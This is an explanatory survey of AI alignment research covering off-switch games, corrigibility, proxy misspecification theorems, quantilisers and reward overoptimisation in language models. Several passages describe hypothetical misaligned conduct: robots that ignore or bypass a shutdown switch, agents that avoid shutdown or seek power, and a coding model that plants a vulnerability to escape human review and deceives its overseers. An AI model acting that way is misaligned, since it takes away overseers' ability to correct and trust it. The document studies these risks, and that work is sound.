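The robot in the off-switch game starts with beliefs about U instead of having to form them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) raises this objection to the version by Wängberg and colleagues, and proves the 2016 results again for a robot that learns preferences with machine learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related gap, which is that the robot in their game can get information only from the human's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide for itself.

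The off-switch game is a simple case of an assistance game, in which a human and an assistant share a reward but at first only the human knows what it is. The assistant has to infer the reward from what the human does. An older name for assistance games is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and the robot infers the weights from the orders. They proved that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the human sometimes makes mistakes. This advantage comes from disobeying bad orders, so a designer who insists on complete obedience gives it up.

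The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose a robot mows a lawn, and its model of the owner's preferences includes only speed. The owner orders it to mow at medium speed because that is the quietest setting. The model can represent a preference for more speed or for less, but not for a medium speed, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and ignores it.

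In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models of human preferences were missing features obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than a robot with exactly the right model, and in the long run they still gained the full advantage over an always-obedient robot. The researchers conclude that it is far better to include too many features than too few. Extra features only slow learning, whereas leaving out a relevant feature is like giving the true preferences zero prior probability, which no number of orders can correct.

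The robot can also be wrong about how often people make mistakes. A Bayesian robot that overestimates its owner's error rate will rely too much on its prior and too little on her orders. Milli and colleagues found that a simpler robot avoids this problem because it takes the same actions whatever error rate it assumes. This robot uses no prior and picks the weights that make the orders most likely.

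The paper also proposes a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have disobeyed each one if it had followed its model. If it would often have disobeyed, the model is probably missing a feature, so the robot keeps obeying. This improved results for robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass this check and still be dangerous. The robot mistakes two different actions for the same one, so it seems to predict every order perfectly. After the trial period, it always carries out the worse of the two, which means it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

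Carey's main example is a programming error. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human prefers. In 10% of cases, the programmers have got a sign wrong, and the robot thinks that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Either value would make the risky action better than the safe one or switching off, so nothing the robot learns about the human can stop it from taking the risky action. The human therefore loses 50 in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which outweighs the gains in the other cases. Adding an off switch doesn't help as long as the robot decides whether to obey it.

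A wrong prior can do the same damage, as Carey notes. Suppose the programmers get the reward right, but the robot starts with a one-in-a-billion probability that the human has the −50 preference. It believes the human gives a wrong order about one time in 200, so each order against the risky action makes that preference about 200 times more likely. After two such orders, the probability is still only about one in 25,000, so the robot still values the risky action at almost exactly 2 and goes ahead. If it had started at one in 100,000, the second order would have raised the probability to almost 30%, and the robot would have switched off.

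Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. In the example, the human could then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeyed, for an average payoff of 0.9. The robot must also have no reason to remove or bypass the module, and Carey found no reward that reliably ensures this. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes giving the agent separate rewards for safety and for its task, ranked so that the task counts only after the safety rewards. Whether the agent obeys the switch then no longer depends on its estimate of how valuable its task is.

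A robot can be impossible to correct in time even if its programming has no errors and it assigns a reasonable probability to what the human wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows this with an example in which a human and a robot take turns building with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. Shape A needs two more blocks beside the stack, while shape B needs one beside it and one on top. The human wants A, but the robot assigns A a probability of only 30%.

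The human puts a block beside the stack. Someone building A would always do this, and someone building B would do it half the time, so the robot's estimate of the probability that the human wants A rises to 46%. This is still less than half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. If the human had put a block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that the human wanted B. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident that the human wants B, no move by the human can get A built.

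Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B would put a block on top, because that move is unambiguous, so the robot now treats a block beside the stack as evidence for A. If the human is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain of A as long as it initially gave A a probability above zero. The proof covers only tasks in which people can signal each goal without giving anything up, and the demonstration had no human participants. Critics of this approach worry that real people may not signal in this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the assumption makes the robot more responsive to people's actions whether or not people signal this way.

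### Assistance games with real people

An assistant can only infer what people want if it understands how they behave. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, studied this problem in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. Their assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The assistant learns a preference prior, an estimate of how likely each plan is, from a set of training houses.

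Training the assistant required simulated players. Those that only maximised reward were poor substitutes for people, because they finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real players finished 25%. The best assistants were trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 sessions.

In tests with a simulated player, the chosen assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the number of actions the player took from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. The study shows that assistance games can work on a much larger scale than before, but it didn't test whether the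 assistant would let anyone switch it off.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) doubts that people in general have a goal as definite as that of a Minecraft player with a blueprint. It draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values can't be measured on a common scale. If he is right, the utility function the assistant is trying to learn does not exist. An assistant can be very unsure which utility function a person has without considering that the person may have none. In that case the truth is missing from its model, as it was for the lawnmower, and more learning from the same model won't add it.

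### Knowing what people want without aiming for it

Assistance games make the human's preferences the agent's goal by definition. Dragan (2024), a co-author of the off-switch game who works on safety at Google DeepMind, says in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* that developers of language models don't know how to do this. In 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it lacked the information that people might value it. Today's language models have this information, but she now worries that developers optimise them for something else, usually a reward learned from human feedback, and have no reliable way to make the models' own information about what people value the target.

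Asking a model what people want is promising but not yet dependable. Dragan describes a model that was asked whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. Its answer was no when it had to give an explanation, and yes when it only had to answer yes or no.

She also imagines a coding model whose learned goal is to deploy as many code changes as possible. It might plant a vulnerability that lets it deploy more changes without human review. If it sincerely believed that people wanted endless code changes, it would have no reason to hide its actions, and people could correct it. But a model that knows people don't want endless changes can succeed only by deceiving them.

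Dragan still recommends that models remain uncertain about the reward instead of settling on a best guess. Feedback may show that a little persuasion is good without showing whether a lot is, and a model should not assume that it is. But uncertainty does not help if the feedback is systematically biased. If people consistently prefer convincing answers to correct ones, more feedback will only make the model more confident that they want convincing answers.

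## Two 2026 theorems on strong optimisers with flawed goals

Biased feedback is one of many ways to give an agent a flawed proxy. Two groups published theorems in 2026 about an agent that optimises such a proxy as well as possible. Marklund and colleagues assumed that the agent knows its environment completely, and calculated how much information about human preferences a safe proxy would need. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a goal that leads to the worst possible outcome could still pass a strict alignment test.

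### Two baselines for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. One, the contemporary value, is the best average true reward a designer can get from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or human preferences. A humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network follows such a policy. It will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. In the energy-grid example, a coding agent that does nothing leaves the operators with the grid they already had. An agent that acts at random would probably also leave the grid unchanged, because getting a code change accepted takes some skill.

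The primordial value is the best average true reward a designer can get from an agent that knows the environment completely but maximises a goal chosen without any information about that environment. Suppose a superintelligent robot gets its reward from an untrained network that scores camera images arbitrarily. The robot would do all it could to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in.

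Neither robot has any information about what people want. The second does more harm because it plans better and knows more about the world. True rewards in the model lie between −1 and 1, and Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be near 0 and the contemporary value to be much higher. An average true reward below a chosen safety threshold between these two values counts as catastrophic. The robot and grid examples make the gap between the values plausible, but the theorems assume it rather than prove it.

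The theorems apply to what Marklund and colleagues call consequentialist goals, which score outcomes, such as whether a patient is cured. They don't cover goals that score the actions themselves, such as imitating what a person would do.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over all the environments that might be real. Any very specific outcome has low attainability. For example, an exact record of a power grid's next year depends on the weather and on millions of customers, so hardly any policy could reliably produce a particular record.

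Marklund and colleagues assume that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other, and that they are also independent of what is attainable. They prove that if the agent's average true reward reaches the safety threshold, then

bits about preferences in the proxy ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × KL(threshold, baseline)

The attainability here is that of the most attainable outcome. The KL term is the divergence between two biased coins whose probabilities of heads are the threshold and the baseline, respectively. The baseline is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of such an agent's true reward.

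Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the baseline is 0.01 and the attainability is one in a million. The KL term is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.01) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits

Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula using a toy case with the same numbers. Every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. One outcome in 100 is safe, and one in a million is attainable. They also assume that blindly chosen policies lead to safe outcomes fairly often, say 60% of the time, so the contemporary value is 0.6.

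They then sort the outcomes at random into a million groups and pick one group at random to be attainable. The agent knows which group was picked, but the designer had to write the proxy without knowing. The agent brings about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. For the agent to be safe half the time, the top-scoring outcome must be safe in about half of the million groups. If the proxy carried no information about preferences, the top-scoring outcome would be safe in only 1% of them. Raising the rate from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits per group. Because rewards are independent, information about one group doesn't help with any other, so the designer must convey at least 2.33 million bits in total.

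That is only about 290 kilobytes. If the designer conveys her preferences by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice carries at most one bit, so she needs to make at least 2.3 million choices, which would be difficult but possible. The requirement becomes impractical if attainability is much lower, reaching about 290 gigabytes at one in a trillion. The rarity of safe outcomes matters much less, since lowering the baseline from 0.01 to 0.0001 only raises the number of bits needed per group from 2.3 to 5.6.

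Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger totals for the coding agent. A full record of its future prompts, data and logs could take terabytes to specify, they estimate, and the proxy would have to cover millions or billions of such records in case the preferred ones proved unattainable. But the formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long they take to describe. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking out a safe one takes less than 7 bits, however long its description is. Terabytes per outcome would be needed only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

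The formula also depends on what the designer knows about the world. Attainability is an average over environments because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which environment is real. If she knew, she could choose an outcome the agent could certainly reach, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 million bits to 2.3 bits. The danger in this theorem therefore comes from an agent that learns much more about the world than its designer knew when she set its goal.

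### Preferences that generalise

Real preferences are correlated across outcomes. Someone who objects to a blackout on Tuesday will object to one on Wednesday. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same true reward, and rewards are independent between clusters. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the agent's best chance of reaching any outcome in the cluster.

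They argue that this hardly helps. If the environment involves no chance and similar outcomes are attainable in exactly the same environments, a whole cluster is no more attainable than a single member. But this is the least favourable case. Suppose a cluster contains 10,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them about 1% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to about 230. A broad cluster such as "the lights stay on and nobody has touched the safety settings" may be attainable in nearly every environment. How much a designer must specify depends on how broad the clusters of human preferences are, which the theorem does not establish.

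The approach in *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) centres on this question. Designers write many specific requirements instead of one proxy. Each requirement has its own measure of failure, a set of situations it applies to and a threshold for how much failure is acceptable. A self-driving car might have one requirement for imitating human drivers on ordinary roads and another for avoiding collisions in rare emergencies. Once the car meets the imitation requirement, it gets no credit for imitating people more closely, so better imitation can't make up for hitting pedestrians.

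The designers train the system on some requirements and test it on new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove how many tests this takes. They score each violation by the square of its size and compare the average score on the new requirements with the average on the training requirements. To estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test examples. These numbers do not grow with the size or complexity of the system.

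The guarantee applies to requirements and situations drawn from the same distributions as the tests. An agent could pass if it recognises a test and behaves differently elsewhere, or if it finds a harmful plan only in a situation that the tests did not include. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that they have not solved how to choose requirements that capture what people want, or how to tell when a system will generalise to new requirements. Their result makes it possible to check whether good behaviour generalises, and this is where Marklund and colleagues make their most pessimistic assumption.

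### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent optimises it weakly. They start from the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or human preferences, and spread probability evenly over them. This is a behaviour prior. The agent then chooses a new distribution over policies to maximise

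λ × average proxy reward − KL divergence from the starting distribution

A small λ keeps the agent close to where it started, and a large λ lets it pursue the proxy almost without restraint. They prove that, however few bits a designer can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ raise the average true reward above its current value. The only condition is that some of the starting policies may turn out to be better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law because the agent does best with neither too much optimisation nor too little.

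The reason is easiest to see when λ is very small, because the change in average true reward is then roughly λ times the covariance of the proxy and the true reward across the starting policies. Optimising a proxy that tends to rank the better starting policies higher therefore improves the average true reward, even if the proxy is badly wrong about policies the agent would find only by searching much harder.

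The law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. The improvement may be tiny, and a designer who can't measure true reward will struggle to tell when λ is too large. Marklund and colleagues compare the law to two common practices, keeping a language model close to its base policy and stopping its training early, and interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. If they are right, these practices work partly by restricting what the agent knows, which also limits what it can achieve for people.

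### Fixed goals and frozen models

In these theorems, the agent's goal is fixed before it learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues note that designers could keep updating the goal instead. They could correct the agent as they watch it act, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it could learn about people's wishes from the environment. Each would reduce how much the designers had to specify in advance. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether updating would be enough to prevent catastrophe. Updating also requires an agent that accepts corrections, and Cross and colleagues warn that a strong maximiser might try to get around them.

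Most current AI systems also differ from the theorem's agent in that developers train them with reinforcement learning, stop early and deploy them with frozen parameters. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but a system trained on an objective need not maximise it. They acknowledge that a frozen system does not explicitly optimise anything once deployed, and that researchers still need to work out when such a system is safe. To apply the bound to a deployed language model, one would have to show that the model acts as if it were maximising a score for outcomes and is very good at it.

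### A test that one wrong state can defeat

Cross and colleagues describe researchers who train an agent until its value function, which scores every possible state of the world, passes a test of similarity to human values, and then let the agent optimise the world. Cross and colleagues treat an optimiser as a rule that produces a new distribution over states from three inputs: the optimiser's power k, the value function it targets and a starting distribution, which is again a behaviour prior. At k = 0, the new distribution is the same as the starting one. As k rises, the average score on the target never falls, and as k grows without limit, almost all the probability moves to the states with the highest scores.

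A value function is catastrophic if pursuing it drives average human value to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit. This must hold for every optimiser and every starting distribution that gives each state some probability. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophe, in which average human value ends up at or below a chosen level.

In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, each scored from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states in which the agent's score differs from the human one. If people give no state a score of exactly 1, a catastrophic value function can pass whenever the test allows even one score to differ. One such function copies the human scores but gives the worst state a 1.

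Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches at a junction where two trains are arriving. Each train can go straight or turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Train 1 | Train 2 | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns | 0.0 | 1.0 |

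The agent agrees with people about three out of four states, but if it is powerful enough, it will almost certainly crash the trains. Twenty such switches have more than a million possible states, so an agent with the same flaw could pass a test that tolerated one error in a million.

A value function must contain more errors to be catastrophic if people regard several states as perfect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 states are perfect. If one of them kept its score of 1, no state could score higher, and some optimiser would settle on that perfect state. A catastrophic value function must therefore score all 50 wrongly, as well as one bad state, so a test that allows errors in fewer than 5.1% of states rules it out. Cross and colleagues prove this for human values that take at least three levels.

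Their second model has a continuous range of states, such as the possible positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. The test now limits how often the agent's score differs from the human one by more than a small tolerance. A catastrophic value function can pass however strict the test is. The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point, so that the worst state gets the highest score. If the spike is thin enough, random sampling will rarely hit it.

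However, a rare error can lead to catastrophe only if it is large. Suppose the agent's scores were within 0.05 of the human ones in every state. The state it ranked highest could then be at most 0.1 worse than the best state, because its score could be at most 0.05 too high and the best state's at most 0.05 too low. A tight limit on a proxy's largest error would therefore rule out catastrophes that tests of how often it is wrong cannot. But nobody can check every state, and a strong optimiser will look for the states that the proxy overrates most.

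### Caring about the right things in the wrong proportions

Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is artificial. Leaving something out of the goal is a more natural mistake. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled human value as depending on several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources. Their agent optimises a proxy that includes only some of these attributes. They proved that if optimisation settles on a final state, the omitted attributes end up at their minimum, because the agent moves every useful resource to the attributes in its proxy.

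Suppose a company divides ten hours of staff time between preventing outages and maintaining equipment, and the value of each is the square root of the hours spent on it. At first the staff spend two hours on each and are idle for six, so the total value is 2.83. An agent that counts only outages moves the six idle hours to preventing them, which raises the total to 4.24. It then moves the last two hours from maintenance too, and the total falls to 3.16. The company is still better off than at the start because the value of maintenance can't fall below zero in this example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that the harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. If its minimum is low enough, optimisation is certain to push total value below any chosen level.

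*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) discusses everyday proxies such as test scores for education and GDP for welfare. Neth finds the work of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell insightful but objects that it covers only proxies that leave out attributes people care about. A proxy can also include all of these attributes but combine them too simply.

Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion in their third model. The agent's score rises with every attribute that people value, but it may trade them off differently than people do. Such an agent always moves towards efficient states, where no attribute can improve unless another gets worse. They prove that it can still bring human value down to any level found among those states. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent whose score rises with both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may spend its whole budget on huge numbers of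 meals that satisfy nobody.

Suppose a budget of 10 units buys attributes a and b, people value 2a + b, and the agent values a + 2b. The agent buys 10 units of b, which people value at 10, while 10 units of a would have been worth 20 to them. This is the worst way to spend the whole budget, but still better than spending nothing. An agent of this kind can reach the lowest human value in the entire feasible set only if some efficient state beats no other state on every attribute at once. Cross and colleagues regard worlds with such a state as possible but not very natural.

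A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a toy environment in which the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except at one state, which is useful only as a step towards something else. The proxy gives a small reward for being in that state, and the policy with the highest average proxy reward is to stay there. This mistake is easy to make because people often praise progress.

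### What the starting distribution changes

Catastrophe in the sense of Cross and colleagues happens for every starting distribution because k grows without limit. Real optimisation has limits, and the starting distribution then matters a great deal. Suppose a language model can give three answers to a question:

| Answer | Starting probability | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
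| Vague | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Flattering | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is the average of an answer's true value and its charm, for which the answers score 0.34, 0.36 and 0.88. One of the optimisers that Cross and colleagues describe multiplies each starting probability by e^(k × proxy score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same rule for language models trained on a reward with a KL penalty for leaving the base policy. There, k is 1 divided by the penalty's weight, so a weight of 0.1 gives k = 10. The agent in Goldilocks' law also follows this rule, with λ in place of k.

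The next table shows the average true value at different levels of k. Its last column repeats the calculation for a base policy that gives the flattering answer one-hundredth as often.

| Optimising power k | Flattering answer starts at 0.02 | Flattering answer starts at 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| 600 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

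Weak optimisation helps because the proxy correctly scores the careful answer above the vague one. With the original base policy, the average peaks at about 0.86 when k is near 30. After that, the vague answer has almost disappeared, and more optimisation mainly moves probability from the careful answer to the flattering one.

The flattering answer overtakes the careful one when its higher score has made up for its lower starting probability. This happens at

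k = ln(0.49 ÷ 0.02) ÷ (0.64 − 0.62) ≈ 160

If the flattering answer starts at 0.0002, it overtakes at about 390. A better behaviour prior therefore delays the failure, but each further delay of 230 requires making the flattering answer another hundred times rarer. The size of the proxy's error matters more directly. If the flattering answer scored 0.82 instead of 0.64, it would overtake at about 16 with the original base policy and 39 with the better one.

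Cross and colleagues require every state to have some starting probability, because a probability of exactly zero would permanently remove the flattering answer. Their definition of an optimiser also includes one that jumps straight to the highest-scoring state as soon as k is above zero. No starting distribution that gives every state some probability delays such an optimiser. The protection in the table exists only for agents that reweight what they would have done anyway. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that deliberately limit optimisation, such as quantilisers, which choose from the top fraction of available actions instead of always taking the best.

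None of this caution is needed if the proxy is correct. Gans proves that reweighting by the true value never lowers the average, for any k. In the example, this reweighting gives an average of 0.89 at k = 10, and more optimisation brings it closer to 0.9. He also shows that a spurious feature in the reward, such as charm, can come to dominate as the penalty shrinks.

### How likely a bad goal is

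Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic value functions can pass their tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. They expect the most natural value functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each value function that training might produce. They suggest giving simpler functions more weight, but the choice of universal Turing machine, which also determined how well AIXI performed, can make the probability of any given function arbitrarily large or small.

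Marklund and colleagues calculate an average over possible human preferences, so their result shows what to expect, not just what could happen. This holds only if preferences are as unpredictable as the theorem assumes.

Other researchers have tried to show by counting goals that dangerous ones are common. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain means, such as acquiring resources and staying in operation, help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) define power as the average ability to get future reward across possible reward functions, and prove that an agent with more options usually has more power.

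In a simplified version of the counting, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state forever, or enter a room and settle in any of three other states. If the four states have different rewards, there are 24 ways to assign those rewards. The best state is in the room in 18 of them, so a patient agent avoids shutdown in three quarters of the cases. Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

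In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that these results fall far short of predicting catastrophe. Even if power is useful for many goals, many agents may not pursue it, and those that do may not go so far as to permanently disempower humanity. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

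Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown matters mainly if an agent is already doing something terrible, and the theorems do not show that it is. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most reward functions would favour Dreamland. If agents would go there, designers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

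Thorstad's last objection is that shuffled rewards are weak evidence of which goals an agent is likely to have. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, and there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but neither fact makes it likely that he could have grown up with a robber's values. Turner and colleagues' model contains no training process, so it cannot show which goals training tends to produce.

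This is the strongest of his objections, and it also weakens the case for treating human preferences as independent random draws, but it does not show that training produces good goals. To argue that it does, Thorstad relies partly on what language models understand. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours to test cancer treatments faster. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer is good evidence of an accurate preference prior, but much weaker evidence about which goal a far more capable system would pursue.

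Thorstad's point about having several goals is also less reassuring for strong optimisers than for people. The restaurant agent cares about customer satisfaction and still sacrifices all of it for more meals. But Thorstad is right that an agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned without being dangerous. If an agent's scores are only slightly wrong in every state it can reach, even perfect optimisation does little harm. The danger comes from a proxy that is slightly wrong almost everywhere and very wrong in a few states that only a strong optimiser would find.

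## Keeping an optimiser close to a model of trusted behaviour

Designers can't list in advance every state that a proxy badly overrates. If they have examples of people doing the job acceptably, they can instead limit how far the agent departs from what those people do. This safeguard, a behaviour prior, can reduce the harm from a wrong goal even when nobody knows what is wrong with the goal. How well it works depends on whether the agent stays close to what people actually do or only to a learned model of their behaviour.

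### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantiliser. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how the agent ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring 10%, and the actions in that group that people take more often are more likely to be chosen.

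Suppose the outage agent's base distribution is the behaviour of experienced engineers, who loosen the alarm thresholds in one of every 10,000 decisions. Loosening them has the highest expected score, so it is always in the top fraction.

| Fraction kept (q) | Chance of loosening the thresholds | Divergence from the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.01% | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 3.3 bits |
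| 0.01 | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 13.3 bits |

A quantiliser never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Its expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the expected harm from the engineers' own actions, however badly the proxy misjudges that harm. For a 0.1-quantiliser, the limit is ten times as much. Greater competence does not weaken this bound, because a planner that ranks actions more accurately still has to choose at random from the top fraction.

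Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm gets a higher expected score. An alternative is to give the agent a bonus for choosing likely actions and let it take the action with the highest total of score and bonus. The essay *when to use quantilization* points out that such an agent tends to settle on a single action, which may contain all the hidden harm.

The bound is useful only if disasters are rare enough under the base distribution. If the engineers cause one disaster in 10,000 decisions, a 0.01-quantiliser may cause one in 100. Repeated decisions also weaken the bound. If the agent quantilises each of ten decisions separately with q at 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10 billion times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

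*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines another assumption, that there is a limit to how much good an action can do beyond what the proxy measures. Suppose the engineers' work has large unmeasured benefits that offset some large unmeasured harms. A quantiliser might discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones, so only pure imitation has a guarantee. If the harm has a limit but the benefits do not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

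Carey also compared the methods on three simple control tasks and games. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy reward was how far it leaned. The fully optimised robot leaned forward and fell over. A quantiliser that imitated the top 1% of human-controlled runs did much better than plain imitation of all the runs. Quantilisers beat full optimisation in every task, but in the other two they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task to which the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey notes that the quantilisers had only samples of human play and learned to imitate them imperfectly, so the theory did not fully describe them.

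### Divergence penalties in language models

Developers of language models usually use a softer limit. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence from the base policy

The weight β sets how strict the penalty is. The best policy under this rule reweights the base policy's answers, as in the example of the flattering answer. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a bound on this reweighting. If rewards lie between −B and B, no answer becomes more than e^(2B/β) times as likely as it was under the base policy. The equivalent limit for a quantiliser is 1/q. With B at 1, the limit is about 7 when β is 1 but about 485 million when β is 0.1, so a weak penalty offers almost no protection against a rare and very harmful answer.

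Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model moves away from its base policy. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true objective. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of answers, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The score from the 6-billion-parameter model rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

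One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This produces a divergence of ln(n) − (n − 1)/n nats, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain in true score closely follows

gain = d × (α − βd)

Here α is how quickly the true score improves at first, and β (no longer the penalty's weight) is how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. By this formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the divergence at which it peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the best fit replaced βd with β log d.

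Gao and colleagues found that the true score at any given divergence was about the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning diverges much further than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a divergence budget that is safe for one method may be too loose or too strict for another.

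They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gave better answers from the start and gained less from optimisation. Its true score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same, so the more capable model was no more prone to overoptimisation in this experiment. This evidence is limited because it covers only two sizes of a model that is now very old, and the model wrote short answers that left little room for planning.

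Later work found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted well. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, and correcting for length did not stop the decline. The effect of adding preference data is less clear. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped beyond about 2,000 comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they found no explicit law for this effect.

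### When a small divergence buys a large reward

If a proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the true score, but by less than the proxy score, as in the optimiser's curse. Because the true score declined instead, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors in their proxies must take some other form.

A KL penalty may fail because very large errors are too common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially, as with wealth in most countries, and light-tailed otherwise. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty works can depend on whether the errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed.

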